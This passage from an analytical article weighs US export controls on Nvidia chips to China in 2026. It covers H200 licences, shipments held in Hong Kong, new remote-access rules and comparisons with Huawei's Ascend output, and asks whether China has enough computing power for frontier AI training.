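That cap makes McGuire's three million H200s unrealistic. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, a fifth of them from the Hopper generation, and about half as many in 2024. Even if every Hopper chip from 2025 and every chip from 2024 had been an H200 sold in the United States, the cap would have been about 1.6 million. Nvidia could have raised the cap by selling more H200s in the United States in 2026, but reaching 3 million would have required total American sales of 6 million. McGuire published his estimate a month before the government announced the cap.

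The government went back to limiting TPP alone in its November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. A data centre that fills its allowance with H200s has twice the total memory bandwidth of one that fills it with B300s, so a company that mainly needs decode could do much more of it under the same limit by using the older chips.

### Where sales stood in late 2026

The licences led to few deliveries at first. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more Chinese companies had permission to buy but had received almost nothing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

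Washington approved sales to ten companies, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At 100,000 each, they could buy up to a million H200s. That is a third of McGuire's figure, but still more than Huawei's expected 2026 output by either throughput or bandwidth.

The Chinese government has prevented most of these chips from reaching the mainland. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval of large-scale imports, and that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. The chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds as much total throughput as Huawei's expected 2026 output.

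Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She didn't explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

Revenue of $2.4 billion is hard to reconcile with 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since it would mean a price of only $4,000 each. At $20,000 each, it would buy 120,000 chips. Nvidia may not have recorded all the shipments as sales yet, or the Reuters figure may be too high. Earlier sales probably don't explain the gap, because Li found almost no deliveries by July.

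The new limits on remote access may matter more than the end of H200 sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. ChinaTalk put this remote capacity at about a million H100e, more than Huawei's entire 2026 output. Data centres that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

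Remote use could be much larger by now. Technopolis News cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the rules could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. If all of that revenue came from B300s at $40,000 each, it would represent 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e, about as much as McGuire's three million H200s. The true figure is probably lower, because the revenue also includes networking equipment and some of the lost sales may be to customers outside China.

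### Did the controls cause the gap?

Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, but that alone doesn't show that export controls work. Nvidia already had better chips and more mature software before October 2022, and Huawei might have stayed far behind without any restrictions.

Limits on selling Nvidia chips to China could even have raised Huawei's share. Without them, Chinese companies would probably have bought more chips from Nvidia and fewer from Huawei. Only the controls on Huawei's access to chipmaking equipment, HBM, and TSMC's factories could have lowered its share.

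There is good evidence that these supply controls limit Huawei. Export restrictions stop China from importing the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Epoch says SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch expects this twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

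The controls have also affected the design of Huawei's chips. With free access to foreign suppliers, Huawei would have had much less reason to shrink its dies for the 950 series or to give the 950PR slower memory.

However, the restriction on HBM explains only a small part of the gap between Huawei and Nvidia. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei could have finished about 46 percent more Ascends in 2025 with unlimited memory. That would have raised its output from about 6 percent of Nvidia's to about 9 percent. Most of the remaining gap exists because Huawei could get fewer dies and its chips were slower. Equipment controls affect both, but Nvidia's designs and its greater manufacturing capacity at TSMC also contribute to the gap.

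Breaches of the controls also complicate the evidence. Moolenaar cites the foreign parts in the 910C as proof that Chinese factories couldn't make such a chip on their own, but those parts also mean that Huawei's 2025 output partly reflects how badly the foundry controls were breached. The 2026 and 2027 figures should be a better test of the controls, because Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile by the end of 2026.

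The effect of limiting Nvidia's sales is easier to see in China's total supply. McGuire says China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China still bought that share of Nvidia's output, it would receive 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e in 2026 alone, five or six times what Huawei is expected to make. This probably overstates the effect, since American companies' spending on data centres has grown so much that China's share would have fallen anyway. But even half as much would be more than twice Huawei's expected output.

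By late 2026, Beijing was responsible for part of the shortage. McGuire wrote that China's refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Washington then offered a chip more than six times as powerful, and Beijing still restricted it. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, but the refusal fits better with what the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News. He said Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry. Sacks reached a similar conclusion within days of the H200 announcement. He thought China had worked out the American strategy, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

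### Does China have enough?

A country can have a small fraction of its rival's computing power and still have enough for a particular purpose. DeepSeek's founder reportedly thought that 200,000 Ascend 950s, less than a fifth of the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, could train a model as large as the world's biggest. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham's lower estimate of the chips' training speed would raise the number needed to 400,000 or 500,000. That is more than the expected supply of 950DTs, the version meant for training, but China could make up the difference with 910Cs or Nvidia chips.

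China probably has enough computing power for at least one very large training run. Supplying several competing companies, running their experiments and serving their users at the same time would be much harder. Chinese companies also don't depend only on Ascends. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres abroad.

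McGuire replies that demand keeps rising, and that the computing power needed for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, if a frontier run took 200,000 Ascend 950s one year, the next year's would take 840,000. This is a strong argument if the goal is to keep up with the largest American models. It matters much less for surveillance, military software or other uses that can rely on an existing model.

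He also says China's production is growing only linearly while demand grows exponentially. In his aggressive case, Huawei's total TPP rises by about the same amount each year, from 10 billion in 2025 to 21 billion in 2026 and 32 billion in 2027. But if all the 950s in that case were 950DTs, Huawei's total memory bandwidth would more than double each year. Huawei is unlikely to get enough HBM to build that many 950DTs, but the growth looks linear partly because he measures it in TPP.

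A Council on Foreign Relations article on the H200 decision reports that DeepSeek's founder and China's premier, Li Qiang, have publicly named US chip controls as the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. Moolenaar's letter cites a report that the government was rationing SMIC's capacity so that Huawei's orders came first. Yet Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, which suggests that it would rather accept the shortage for now than depend on Nvidia.
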